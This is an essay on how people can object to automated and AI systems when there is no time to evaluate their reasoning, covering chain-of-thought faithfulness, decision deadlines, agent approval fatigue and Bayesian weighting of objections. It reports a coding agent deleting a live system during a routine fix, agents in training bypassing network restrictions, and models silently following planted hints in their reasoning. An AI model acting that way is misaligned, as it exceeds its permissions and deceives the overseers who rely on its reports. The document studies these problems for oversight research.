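# Objecting to a Machine When There Is No Time to Evaluate Its Reasoning

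## What it means to object to a machine you cannot evaluate

An objection to an automated system is a person's signal that its output or action is wrong, whether or not the person can say why. Physicians, drivers and pilots sometimes have to object before they can find out whether the machine is right, because any harm would happen first. The problem predates modern AI. Engineers and psychologists have written about it for decades, at first with chemical plants, power stations and cockpits in mind. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act now requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) observes that many fields regard such oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard.

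Take a constructed case from a chemical plant.

- **Second 0.** The control computer sounds an alarm for an overheating reactor and recommends flooding it with cold water.
- **Second 3.** The operator doubts the alarm, because the pressure ought to be climbing too and the gauge is steady.
- **Second 20.** If the reactor is overheating and nobody has flooded it, it bursts. If it was fine and somebody has flooded it, the sudden cold cracks the lining and the contents leak.
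- **Second 243.** Had she started at second 3, the operator would now finish tracing the alarm back to its sensors, and would know whether it was sound.

Her time budget, the time between the alert and the last moment when acting can still change the outcome, is twenty seconds. When she begins to doubt, seventeen seconds remain, and the check takes about fourteen times that long.

Her reaction at second 3 is only noticing, and it is private. It becomes an objection when she calls out to a colleague that the alarm is wrong, or presses a key that registers disagreement. An override replaces or cancels what the machine recommends or does, which here means locking the water valve shut. Evaluation means checking the machine's grounds well enough to judge whether its output is right in this case, which here takes the four minutes of tracing. Adjudication settles which side of a disagreement is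 right, by reasons or through a third party. It need not involve examining the machine's grounds. A colleague who reads an independent thermometer on the vessel can adjudicate without knowing how the alarm works.

In practice, objecting, overriding and evaluating do not always occur together. A trainee can object without having access to the valve. An operator can override a noisy panel by silencing it, without thinking the alarm is mistaken. An accident investigator evaluates the machine months later, when it is too late to override it.

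Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give four conditions for an overseer who can reliably reduce risk: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. An override needs causal power, and they warn against "pseudo-options" such as a stop button that does not work. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to act well in it, which is possible even when the overseer is ignorant of a good deal. Evaluating the machine is therefore only one of several ways to gain it. The operator's ignorance at second 3 matters because the plant has no third action that is acceptable whether or not the alarm is right. If it had one, she would already know enough to act well.

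*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) sets a stricter standard, under which meaningful control requires understanding, intervention and traceable responsibility. By that standard, the operator does not control the reactor even with her hand on a working valve. The looser condition seems more useful for short deadlines because it concerns what a person must know to avert the harm, and almost no one with less than a minute could meet a requirement for understanding.

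### Time, opacity and expertise

A person may be unable to evaluate a machine because there is too little time, because nobody can inspect how it reached its output (opacity), or because the person lacks the expertise to judge what can be inspected. Remedies tend to address only one of these problems.

Suppose a radiologist has no deadline for reviewing an X-ray that an AI tool has marked as lung cancer. She can study the image all afternoon and still not learn what in it produced the mark. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes clinicians as reviewers who must watch for errors "often with limited insight into how or why" the AI reached its conclusion. A biopsy would show whether the patient has cancer without anyone having evaluated the tool.

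An operator may be unable to check a machine's reasoning in time even when none of it is opaque. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) considered process computers that follow fully specified rules. An operator could read every rule, but the computer applies them faster than she can, to more variables and by more exact criteria. Bainbridge concluded that no operator can check in real time that the computer is applying the rules correctly.

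Expertise alone is not enough either. If a trained neural network drives the alarm, even the reactor's own designer, seated at the panel at second 0, has only twenty seconds and cannot see what the alarm is based on. Missing expertise can also be the only barrier. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gives the example of experienced programmers who over-rely on an AI agent when it writes in a language new to them. They can see the code and need not be under time pressure.

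### Why an explanation may not help

An obvious remedy for opacity is to have the machine show its reasons. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, already do something similar when they write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Some driving systems write similar text before they plan a path.

At about four words a second, a person can read only about seventy words of a machine's reasoning in seventeen seconds. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model in its "thinking" mode wrote hundreds of steps per mathematics problem, sometimes more than a thousand.

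Perhaps a hurried reader could skim for the steps that matter. Du and colleagues tested whether the text gives those steps away. They measured a step's importance as

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the probability that the model reaches its eventual answer when it continues from the text so far, s, and Q(s, a) is the same probability once step a is in place. They estimated both by letting the model continue fifty times from each point. In one geometry problem, two self-checking steps read almost alike. One changed nothing, and the other raised the probability from about 52 to about 94 percent. Language models that judged the steps by their text beat a simple baseline at finding the important ones and fell well short of the achievable ceiling. A physician reading about a patient might do better than a model reading about triangles, though hardly in seventeen seconds.

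A one-sentence explanation would be short enough to read in the time available, but it would still have to be faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the output. Faithfulness is separate from accuracy, which concerns only whether the output is right.

The evidence from driving systems is discouraging. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) found that removing a driving model's written reasoning barely changed its planning scores, while removing information about the car's own motion and route lowered them sharply. They proposed that the reasoning is a byproduct of training and does not cause the plan. Their comparison could not show whether a particular trained model relies on its written reasoning in a particular scene.

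In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reasoning that four driving models write affects the path they plan. They held the scene fixed, rewrote the reasoning (from "nudge left" to "nudge right", for example) and measured how far the planned path moved, after subtracting the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning. They compared this with the shift caused by blanking the cameras. In two models, AutoVLA and ORION, changing the meaning of the text moved the path by about 3 percent of that shift on average, while deleting the text or replacing it with filler moved it by about 16 percent. Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5 was more sensitive to meaning, at 14 to 19 percent.

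They also compared stated direction with actual direction. When AutoVLA's reasoning specified left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset. Alpamayo-1.5's path did so in 71 of 155, slightly less often than expected by chance. The measure is rough, since a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend can still finish to the right, but a gap that wide is hard to attribute to bends alone.

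AutoVLA's words have little effect on where the car goes, but they predict it fairly well. A passenger with three seconds could use that prediction to decide whether to brake, but not to judge whether the car had a good reason for its action. Even if the prediction is usually right, it may fail in the unusual case where someone wants to object. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) describes tests in which small changes to the camera image changed a related model's actions, sometimes causing collisions, while its stated rationale stayed the same.

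Models show a similar gap on medical questions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded. When they blanked out the part of a question that a reasoning step relied on, the answer changed only about 10 percent of the time. That figure alone proves little, because exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. Planted hints provided stronger evidence. When a hint pointed to a wrong option, the models chose it in 74 to 85 percent of cases. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, and the other two models' explanations almost never did.

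A correct answer also doesn't show that the explanation given with it is faithful. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), which used 150 questions of the same type, reports that correct answers often came with less faithful explanations than incorrect ones. A plausible cause is that the answer to an easy question is settled before the reasoning begins. Du and colleagues found something similar in mathematics, where easier problems produced fewer reasoning steps that made any difference to the answer.

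Faithfulness varies a great deal between models. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) planted hints in 498 questions for twelve openly available models and counted how often the reasoning acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer. The rates ran from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. Earlier work cited by Young had found 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. More worrying for someone in a hurry, a keyword count found hints in about 87.5 percent of the long reasoning traces but only about 28.6 percent of the answers that followed, which are the part short enough to read.

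Pointing a person to evidence she can check herself can help within seconds. If the reactor alarm came with the line "sensor 4 reads 310 degrees, its neighbours 180", the operator would have good reason to suspect sensor 4, whether or not the line accurately described how the computer worked.

### Advice, veto, interruption and handover

How much an objection can accomplish also depends on what the machine does if the person does nothing. In the timeline above, the computer only advises, so the reactor stays dry unless the operator acts, and the operator overrides the recommendation by not following it.

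Now suppose the computer announces at second 0 that it will open the valve at second 15 unless someone vetoes. Silence counts as consent, so if she hesitates for twelve seconds after her first doubt, the valve opens.

Alternatively, the computer could open the valve at once and she could have a button to close it. But by second 3 there is already water in the vessel, and closing the valve then may leave the reactor half flooded, a state neither she nor the computer would have chosen.

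A machine can also hand the task back. At second 0, the computer stops regulating the temperature and sounds an alarm to alert her. She may well think it should have continued, but objecting does not help, because she now has to run the reactor herself. An automated car does the same when it requires the driver to resume driving, and researchers have measured that case separately. Such a handover needs a person who already knows what is going on. Gaube and colleagues distinguish it from error detection, in which the overseer has to recognise a bad output and decide whether to override it.

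Product labels can be misleading. If a veto window is too short for anyone to read the announcement, people can only interrupt the machine, and if the water cannot be drained, they cannot even do that. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to prevent it.

### Misses, false alarms and the cost of only watching

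A detector's sensitivity is the share of real problems for which it raises an alarm. Its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases for which it raises an alarm. Suppose the computer tests the reactor 1,000 times and the reactor is really overheating in 50 of them. If the alarm sounds in 48 of those 50, its sensitivity is 96 percent. If it also sounds in 19 of the 950 harmless cases, its false alarm rate is 2 percent. The false alarm rate is different from the share of alarms that are false, which here is 19 out of 67, or 28 percent.

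The same measures apply to the operator. Her sensitivity is the share of the machine's errors that she objects to, and her false alarm rate is the share of its correct outputs that she objects to. If she objects to everything, she has perfect sensitivity, but her objections are useless because she also objects to every correct output.

Automation bias lowers a person's sensitivity. It means following a machine's wrong output, or missing what the machine failed to flag, when other evidence was available. An operator makes the first error if she responds to a false alarm by flooding a healthy reactor even though the pressure gauge is steady. She makes the second if she ignores a climbing gauge because no alarm has sounded. A person who follows a wrong alarm with no other evidence has been unlucky, and it would be unfair to call her biased.

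The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found automation bias in both experts and novices, and in both teams and individuals, and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Sterz and colleagues are less pessimistic. They describe the benefits of training as inconsistent and point to cases in which operators caught a machine's errors. AHRQ adds that the bias is more likely under time pressure or high workload, and experiments in emergency medicine have since tested this claim.

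People who only monitor a process gradually lose their situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening and what it means. Mitchell and colleagues see this among people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own. After the agent asks for approval again and again, the user stops looking closely at what she approves.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge explained why these problems should be worst when they matter most. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, which tends to be the hard part. She gets little practice at it, and her manual skills fade with disuse, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be a novice again when she has to take over. By then something has usually gone wrong, and the job requires more skill than usual.

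She will also lack background on what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who must act quickly after monitoring has only "minimum information". Vigilance can't make up for this, because even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The automation may even hide a fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control.

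If a plant installed a computer because human judgement was not good enough, on what basis can a human reject the computer's decisions? Bainbridge thought the operator could at most ask whether a decision looked acceptable overall, and she called the monitor's task "impossible".

That goes a little too far. Her paper is an argument with examples and has no experiment of its own, and the impossibility applies to someone who tries to check the computer by redoing its work. The operator at second 3 instead looked at a pressure gauge whose reading the alarm may not have used. A check like that can be quick, and sometimes right, even though it doesn't evaluate the computer's rules.

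Bainbridge's recommendations depended on how quickly a process fails. If it can be left alone for several minutes, the operator has time to work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. If it fails within a few seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. For failures in between, including the twenty-second reactor, she suggested that operators might "buy time" with manual responses they had practised on a realistic simulator until they no longer had to think about them.

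## How much deliberation a deadline allows, and who sets the deadline

At second 3, when the reactor operator begins to doubt the alarm, she can act at once or spend some of her remaining seventeen seconds looking for evidence. Decision theorists treat this as a choice in itself. More thought may improve her action but delays it, and a late action may achieve less. She should keep thinking only while the expected gain in accuracy outweighs the loss from delay.

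### The value of one more check

In the late 1980s, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a rule that game-playing programs should act when no computation has a positive value. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of that value. It is the expected improvement in the decision from performing the computation and then continuing in the best way, minus a penalty for all the computing involved.

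So a check is worthless if no possible result would change the decision. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013), a paper from 1990, describes an Othello program that skipped any line of play that could not alter which move looked best. It won six of eight games against a standard program that searched six moves deep, and examined about 76,000 positions to its opponent's 4.6 million. Likewise, if the operator would keep the valve shut whatever a second thermometer showed, she should not spend four seconds reading it.

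Judging checks one at a time can mislead, though. Suppose the operator would defy the alarm only if the pressure gauge and the thermometer both contradicted it. Neither reading alone would change what she does, so each looks worthless and she reads neither. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) point out in *Selecting Computations* that this rule tends to stop too early, because changing one's mind often takes more than one step. They also prove that the best policy makes, on average, no more checks than the value of knowing the truth divided by the loss from making one check. If certainty would raise the operator's chance of acting rightly from 70 to 100 percent, and each check sets her back the equivalent of 5 percentage points, she should average at most six checks.

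### When the benefit of acting fades

*Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013), a paper from 1987, applies similar reasoning to medicine. Horvitz imagined an automated system in an intensive care unit that estimates the probability that a patient has a certain respiratory condition. The estimate becomes more precise as the system computes, but the patient is gasping for breath in the meantime. Horvitz multiplied the value of the answer by a discount that falls from one towards zero as time passes. The product rises and then falls, and the best time to act is at its peak, even if the analysis is unfinished.

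Some invented numbers show how this works. A person must either follow a machine or reject it, and after t minutes of thought she chooses correctly with probability

p(t) = 0.90 − 0.20e^(−0.5t).

She starts at 70 percent and can approach 90 percent but never reach it. The benefit of a correct act fades as e^(−0.1t), or roughly 10 percent a minute, and a wrong act brings no benefit. Her expected benefit is the product of the two:

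V(t) = 0.90e^(−0.1t) − 0.20e^(−0.6t).

V is highest when e^(0.5t) = 4/3, which gives t = 0.575 minutes, or about 35 seconds. By then her accuracy has risen to 75 percent and a correct act still brings 94 percent of its original benefit, so V is about 0.708, compared with 0.700 if she had acted at once. If she deliberates for more than about 75 seconds, V falls below 0.700 and she would have done better to act at once. After four minutes she would be right 87 percent of the time, but V would be only 0.585.

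She gains less than one point here by finding the perfect moment, but loses more than eleven by thinking for four minutes. Much depends on how fast the benefit fades, which is the only thing that changes in the table.

| Decay rate per minute | Best time to stop thinking | Expected benefit at that time | Worse than acting at once after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3 min 30 s | 0.807 | about 12.5 min |
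| 0.05 | 1 min 47 s | 0.748 | about 4.5 min |
| 0.10 | 35 s | 0.708 | about 75 s |
| 0.15 | at once | 0.700 | any delay |

Once the rate exceeds one seventh, or about 0.14 a minute, no amount of thinking pays for itself.

Flooding the reactor, by contrast, works as well at second 19 as at second 3, but is useless at second 21. If the operator knows exactly when the deadline falls, she loses nothing by thinking until she has to reach for the valve. She may not gain much either, since on the accuracy curve above, seventeen seconds would take her from 70 to about 73 percent. If she doesn't know when the deadline falls, she risks missing it with every second she waits, and the smooth curve is a fair description again. When an opportunity has a constant 10 percent-a-minute risk of closing, the probability that it is still open after t minutes is e^(−0.1t).

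Horvitz and Rutledge (2013), in the 1991 paper *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, tried the theory on simplified emergencies using a program called Protos, with Rutledge as the medical expert. To measure the harm of delay, they asked what risk of instant, painless death a person would accept to be rid of the emergency, rather than receive treatment at a given time.

One of Horvitz and Rutledge's patients had very low blood pressure, caused by either heart failure or low blood volume. Doctors treat heart failure by removing fluid and low blood volume by giving it, and the wrong choice can kill. Protos computed for 115 seconds and recommended treating heart failure. When the researchers lowered the patient's blood pressure further, which made the benefit of that treatment decay eight times as fast, Protos gave the same recommendation after 30 seconds. The first time, it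 stopped because more computing could not have changed its answer, but the second time it stopped while its answer was still uncertain because waiting had become too dangerous.

The program's behavior also gives reason for caution about following the theory closely. Small changes in the assumed harm from delay sometimes reversed the recommendation, and harm that grew faster sometimes made Protos compute for longer. In some runs it kept rating another step of reasoning as worthwhile while the patient's prospects kept getting worse. A person who keeps taking one more look can make the same mistake.

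### What a minute costs in cardiac arrest and stroke

Stieglis, Verkaik and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination*, studied 3,723 Dutch patients who had a witnessed cardiac arrest outside hospital and were in ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic heart rhythm that an electric shock can end. Each extra minute between the emergency call and the first shock was associated with a 6 percent relative decrease in the probability of leaving hospital alive. About half the patients survived, so each minute corresponds to roughly three fewer survivors per hundred patients.

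In 62 percent of cases the first shock came from an automated external defibrillator, which does its own analysis of the heart rhythm. To justify the delay, a bystander who spent a minute evaluating that analysis would have to save more than three lives in a hundred by doing so. The study was observational, and patients who waited longer may have differed in ways that its adjustments missed, but the bias would have to be very large for that minute to be worthwhile.

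A stroke allows more time than a cardiac arrest, in which a five-minute check before a defibrillator shock would lose about thirteen survivors in a hundred. *Specialist PrE-hospital rEDirection for ischaemic stroke thrombectomY (SPEEDY)*, a trial protocol, cites an average loss of 6.7 percentage points in good outcomes for every hour that doctors delay thrombectomy, the removal of a clot from a large vessel in the brain. At that rate, a five-minute check of an AI tool's reading of the scan would reduce good outcomes by a little over half a point. The check would do more good than harm if it turned a bad outcome into a good one for more than about one patient in 180.

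These rates are less certain than they look. In *Time to Endovascular Treatment and Clinical Outcome in Acute Ischemic Stroke*, the odds of a better outcome fell by about 8 percent for every fifteen minutes of delay, or about 28 percent an hour, among 423 patients with a blocked large vessel. Delay had no clear effect among 94 patients with a blockage further along, in the M2 segment. Qiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment time metrics and functional outcomes after endovascular thrombectomy*, followed 288 patients at one Chinese hospital and found that the odds of worse disability rose by 8 percent an hour, about a quarter as steep as the first estimate for large vessels. Doctors know that delay harms most of these patients, but they don't know the rate precisely enough to calculate a stopping time to the minute.

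Delay can also change which answer is right. Doctors treat many strokes with alteplase, a drug that dissolves clots and can cause fatal bleeding. *Door-to-Needle Optimization in Acute Ischemic Stroke* reports a pooled analysis of nine trials in which the odds ratio for a good outcome fell from about 1.75 with treatment within three hours to about 1.26 between three and four and a half hours. The relative increase in fatal bleeding stayed about the same. A doctor who takes longer to decide therefore needs to be surer of the diagnosis before giving the drug. The program Protos applied the same rule and required a higher probability of disease before recommending a treatment as the treatment's benefit fell.

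### What experts do when they cannot compare options

Hardly anyone in an emergency calculates the value of another check, and doing so would take time. Horvitz suggested that under severe pressure a stored default may be better than anything worked out on the spot. Experienced people seem to have many such defaults and a quick way of testing them.

In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1986), the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed experienced fire commanders about how they chose what to do in difficult incidents. The commanders had usually considered only one option, though the researchers had expected them to narrow the choice to two and weigh them.

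Klein called this a recognition-primed decision. The commander recognises a familiar kind of situation, so he knows what to expect, which cues to watch and what response is typical. If there is time, he imagines carrying out that response in this particular building. He goes ahead if it would work and modifies it if he sees a problem. If he can't fix the problem, he turns to the next most typical response. He takes the first option that will do, without asking whether it is the best.

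A failed expectation is also useful. Klein later described a lieutenant whose crew was hosing what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the room was hotter and quieter than such a fire should have made it. The lieutenant ordered everyone out without being able to say why. The main fire was in the basement, and the floor collapsed shortly afterwards.

Such stories come from people's memories of how they decided, and failures are harder to collect because they are more easily forgotten. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was more sceptical than Klein, having spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition. Their joint paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), gives two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. Cues in the environment must be reliably related to what happens next, and the expert must have had enough practice, with good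 feedback, to learn those relationships. Long experience alone doesn't meet the second condition, and Kahneman and Klein agreed that a person's confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to whether it is valid.

Firefighting meets the conditions fairly well, since the commander soon sees whether the water worked, but long-range political forecasting does not. A person objecting to a machine may meet the conditions for judging the situation but not for judging the machine. A nurse who has watched hundreds of infants deteriorate may have good reason to trust her sense that this one is ill. She has less reason to trust her sense that the monitoring software is wrong today if nobody ever tells her which of its earlier alarms were false, or if the manufacturer changed the software last month. With twenty seconds to decide, she would do better to ask whether the baby looks ill than whether the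 software seems reliable.

### Physical and imposed deadlines

A physical deadline is set by a physical process, such as brain tissue dying or pressure building until a reactor bursts, while an imposed deadline comes from workload, policy or design. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether somebody could have allowed more time without changing the physical process.

Many emergencies combine a deadline set by the body with delays that people can reduce. *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* separates the injury that begins within 60 to 90 seconds of circulation stopping from "avoidable delay", such as slow recognition, a late start to chest compressions or a long walk to fetch a defibrillator. A city can't change how soon the injury begins, but it can put defibrillators closer to where people collapse. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026) summarises a new US stroke guideline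 that recommends mobile stroke units, where available, because they allow doctors to identify and treat suitable patients quickly. These units don't slow the damage to the brain, but an earlier start leaves more of the available time for the decision.

Imposed deadlines can be as short as physical ones. The best-known allegation comes from *"Lavender": The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza*, which the journalist Yuval Abraham published in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to the report, officers typically spent about twenty seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, even though they knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. One officer spoke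 of having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether a person is one. In a statement that the Guardian published, it called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. Those directives don't show how long analysts actually spent on each target. The officers' accounts come from a few anonymous people, so they cannot establish how common twenty-second approvals were across the army.

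If the accounts are accurate, the check was nearly worthless in Russell and Wefald's sense, since it could change the decision only when the system had marked a woman. The twenty seconds also had little to do with how fast any target could move. The officers said commanders pressed them for more targets, and one said there is no time in war to investigate every junior militant. If an officer approves sixty targets a day, twenty seconds each adds up to twenty minutes of work. Ten minutes each would add up to ten hours, which two officers could do in a day. Ten minutes may still be too short to judge whether someone is a combatant, but an officer could check more than the person's sex.

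### Approving what an AI agent does

AI agents produce a milder and far more common version of the problem. Many coding agents ask permission before they run a command or edit a file. Reading a request slowly usually does no serious harm, but users feel pressure to hurry because there are many requests and they want to get on with the job. A hundred approvals take about eight minutes at five seconds each, but an hour and forty minutes at a minute each, which may be longer than the user would have needed to do the work alone.

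Mitchell and colleagues describe how repeated prompts wear down attention, and add that agents generate plans, actions and results faster than a person can meaningfully review them. Experienced developers cope by treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or by assuming that code is correct because it passed its automated tests. These shortcuts suit routine work, but Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people do not easily switch from quick judgement to careful analysis in the middle of a task, so a user who has just approved thirty harmless commands is less likely to notice that the next one deletes a database.

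*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) concludes that as agents prove useful, operators review their outputs less critically, lose track of what the agents have done and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give. This is expert judgement based on the research literature and fourteen expert interviews, and the paper does not measure the rate of decline. Its example of what can go wrong after deployment is a December 2025 incident in which a coding agent at Amazon Web Services, given a routine bug to fix, deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a thirteen-hour outage. A routine repair could presumably have waited while somebody considered whether deleting the system was sensible.

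Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in pauses at the points that matter, and employers to rotate reviewers before their attention fails. A company could also authorise the agent in advance to take harmless actions within set limits, which would leave the user fewer requests to review and more time for each. A user who has to approve everything has so little attention for each request that a dangerous one may get no more than a harmless one.

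Extending a deadline helps only if the extra time is spent on a check that could reveal the problem. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) recount in *Who Can Say No?* how agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations bypassed network restrictions between May and July 2026. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July.

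### Does urgency justify a thin review?

People who defend a brief review often say there was no time for a longer one. That is a good defence if a physical process set the deadline and nobody could have started the review sooner. Nobody should blame the reactor operator for not completing a four-minute check in seventeen seconds.

Lack of time is a poor defence where someone could reasonably have allowed more time for review by starting earlier, adding reviewers, sending them fewer cases or holding the action until they had finished. The shortage then results from a decision that needs its own justification. Rosenbacke and colleagues make this argument about AI companies that build systems faster than anyone can check them. They call this "a choice", and propose that companies publish how long they take to build a system and how long they take to check it. The person approving the action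 may not have made that choice, which matters in deciding who should answer for the result.

Defenders reasonably reply that slower review also leads to deaths. On the SPEEDY figure, a hospital that added half an hour to every thrombectomy decision could expect to lose more than three good outcomes per hundred patients. An army that investigates for another day may give a real combatant time to attack. Reviewers are also scarce, and a doctor who spends the morning double-checking an algorithm's output has less time to treat patients.

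The reply is right that moving a deadline has a downside, but that doesn't mean any particular review should be short. To justify a short review, a defender has to say how quickly the benefit of the act fades over the extra minutes and how much harm a mistaken act would do. The worked example treated a wrong act as merely useless, but bombing the wrong house does harm. If a wrong act does as much harm as a prompt correct act does good, and that harm doesn't fade, the best time to stop thinking moves from 35 seconds to about two minutes. Deliberating for that long raises the expected result from 0.40 to 0.50, a much larger gain than in the worked example.

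The two parts of a decision may also have different deadlines. Analysts can often examine whether a person is a combatant days before a strike, but they can settle whether he is in the building, and who is with him, only at the end. When an incoming missile leaves a crew a few seconds to respond, neither question can wait. But when officers have had a man's name on a list for a week, the urgency of the last few minutes can justify a quick check of where he is, but not the failure to check earlier who he is.

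## When an objection is good evidence that the machine is wrong

When the reactor operator calls out at second 3 that the alarm is wrong, her supervisor can learn something about the alarm even if she can't say why she doubts it. He should take her seriously if she hardly ever objects to correct alarms, but he learns nothing if she objects to them as often as to false ones.

### The odds rule

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 20 percent chance is the same as odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the odds that a machine is wrong once somebody has objected:

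odds after the objection = odds before it × (sensitivity ÷ false alarm rate).

Suppose a machine is wrong in 5 percent of cases, and a person objects to 60 percent of its errors (her sensitivity) and 10 percent of its correct outputs (her false alarm rate). In 1,000 cases, the machine makes 50 errors, and she objects to 30 of them. She also objects to 95 of the 950 correct outputs, so 30 of her 125 objections, or 24 percent, are right. The formula gives the same result, since the odds of an error start at 1 to 19 and multiplying them by six gives 6 to 19.

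Her silence is also evidence. Of the 875 outputs she lets pass, 20 are wrong, so when she doesn't object, the chance of error falls from 5 percent to about 2.3 percent.

After she objects, the machine is still probably right. It may be worth overriding anyway, because the two possible mistakes can do very different amounts of harm. Overriding does less harm on average when

odds that the machine is wrong > harm of wrongly overriding ÷ harm of wrongly following.

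With odds of 6 to 19 that the machine is wrong, overriding it is better only if wrongly following it is more than about 3.2 times as harmful as wrongly overriding it. Pausing a drug pump for a minute might easily meet that condition if the alternative is a possible overdose. The rule assumes that rejecting a wrong output leads to the right action, which is reasonable when there are only two options. With more options, it may not, since a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one.

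### Why a better machine makes the same objection weaker

Now suppose engineers improve the machine until it is wrong in only 1 percent of cases, while the person stays as discerning as before. In 1,000 cases, she objects to 6 of the 10 errors and 99 of the 990 correct outputs. Fewer than 6 percent of her objections are right, so overriding is the better choice only if wrongly following is more than 16.5 times as harmful as wrongly overriding. Most of her objections were already false alarms before the improvement, which removed most of the errors she used to catch.

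| Machine's error rate | Chance it is wrong after she objects | Override if wrongly following is worse by a factor of more than |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 0.17 |
| 20% | 60% | 0.67 |
| 5% | 24% | 3.2 |
| 1% | 5.7% | 16.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 167 |

Her sensitivity would probably also change, because the remaining errors may differ from the ones the engineers fixed. If they fixed the obvious ones, she might object to only one of the ten that are left. She objects to correct outputs at the same rate, so her objection would no longer be evidence of an error. If the remaining errors come from something she can see and the machine cannot, she might catch nine of the ten, and about 8 percent of her objections would be right.

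Objections are the weakest evidence of a machine's error when the person and the machine make mistakes on the same cases. If an operator's gauge and a computer both rely on the same faulty sensor, she will agree with the computer when it is wrong. Her failure to object is also weaker evidence that the computer is right, because a second reading from the same sensor adds almost no information. Similarly, an AI system that learned from doctors' diagnoses may have learned their mistakes too. In an extreme case, a person may object to 5 percent of a machine's errors and 10 percent of its correct outputs, which makes her objection a reason to trust the machine slightly more.

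The starting odds should also be those for the kind of output in dispute. In the earlier example, the reactor computer was wrong in 21 of 1,000 tests, with 19 false alarms and 2 misses. A supervisor who starts from that 2 percent will conclude, after an objection from someone with the 60 and 10 percent rates, that the chance of error is about 11 percent. But the operator is objecting to an alarm, and 19 of the computer's 67 alarms were false. A supervisor who starts from that rate will put the chance of error at about 70 percent. If a burst reactor would be twice as bad as a cracked lining, overriding the alarm is better only when the chance that it is false exceeds two-thirds. The supervisor would therefore flood the reactor at 11 percent but not at 70 percent.

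### Facts the machine lacks

An objection is much stronger when it cites a fact the machine has not taken into account. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Suppose a formula gives a 90 percent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. If the professor's doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken his leg, nobody should stick with the formula's prediction.

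Meehl meant this as an exception to his book's finding that statistical formulas generally did at least as well as experts. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes a 1996 preface in which Meehl cited an analysis of 136 later studies, at most 5 percent of which favoured the expert.

A broken leg is a good reason to reject a formula's prediction that a professor will go to the cinema, because it is easy to verify, the formula doesn't account for it, and it all but rules out the trip. People are tempted to treat much weaker evidence, such as "He looked tired this morning", as equally decisive. Someone who objects that the professor is over seventy, when the formula already includes his age, is counting the same fact twice. This mistake is easy to make in an emergency, because a person at the bedside may not know what data the machine used.

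Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, had something close to a broken-leg fact. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, an elderly woman arrived in the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's AI system flagged possible sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The charge nurse told Hart to begin intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, which meant her kidneys were failing, and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, but he refused. A physician who overheard them instead ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

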